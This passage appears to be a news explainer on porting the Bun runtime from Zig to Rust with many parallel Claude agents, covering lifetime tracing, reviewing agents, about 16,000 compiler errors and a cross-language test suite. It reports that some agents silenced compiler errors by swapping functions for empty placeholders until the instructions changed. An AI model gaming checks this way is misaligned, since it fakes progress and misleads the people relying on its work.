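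He wanted to change languages because of Bun's recurring memory errors. A Zig program that frees memory twice, or uses it after freeing it, compiles normally and may crash much later, whereas the compiler rejects most such programs in safe Rust.

Zig is strictly typed, so the agents did not have to guess types as they would have with Python source code. But Zig code does not record how long each piece of data stays in use, information that Rust requires. Before the translation, Sumner had agents trace this for every data structure in the project and record it in a file. He also spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

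Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes in it. None of the code worked at first, and Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script sorted these by component and file, and each agent received a share to fix. The agents could therefore use the compiler's errors to find problems before any part of Bun could run, which they could not have done with tests.

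Some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed the instructions. Others wrote code that compiled but was wrong. In one case, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. Rust freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The compiler can't check what a C library does with an address, but one of the reviewing agents found the mistake.

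Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript and runs against the finished program, so the same tests, with about a million assertions, could run on both the old and new versions to check that they behaved alike. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls this a crucial factor. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and by 14 May the whole suite had passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

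The port shows that agents can translate a very large program into a strictly typed language, but it doesn't show that strict typing made this easier. Nobody ported Bun to a second language for comparison, and Sumner watched and corrected the agents for most of the 11 days. The task was also less strict than CRUST-Bench's. Sumner asked for Rust that closely resembled the Zig code and left removing `unsafe` code for later, so the compiler checked less than it would in safe Rust. If the tests had been written in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and the same misunderstanding could have ended up in both the program and its tests.
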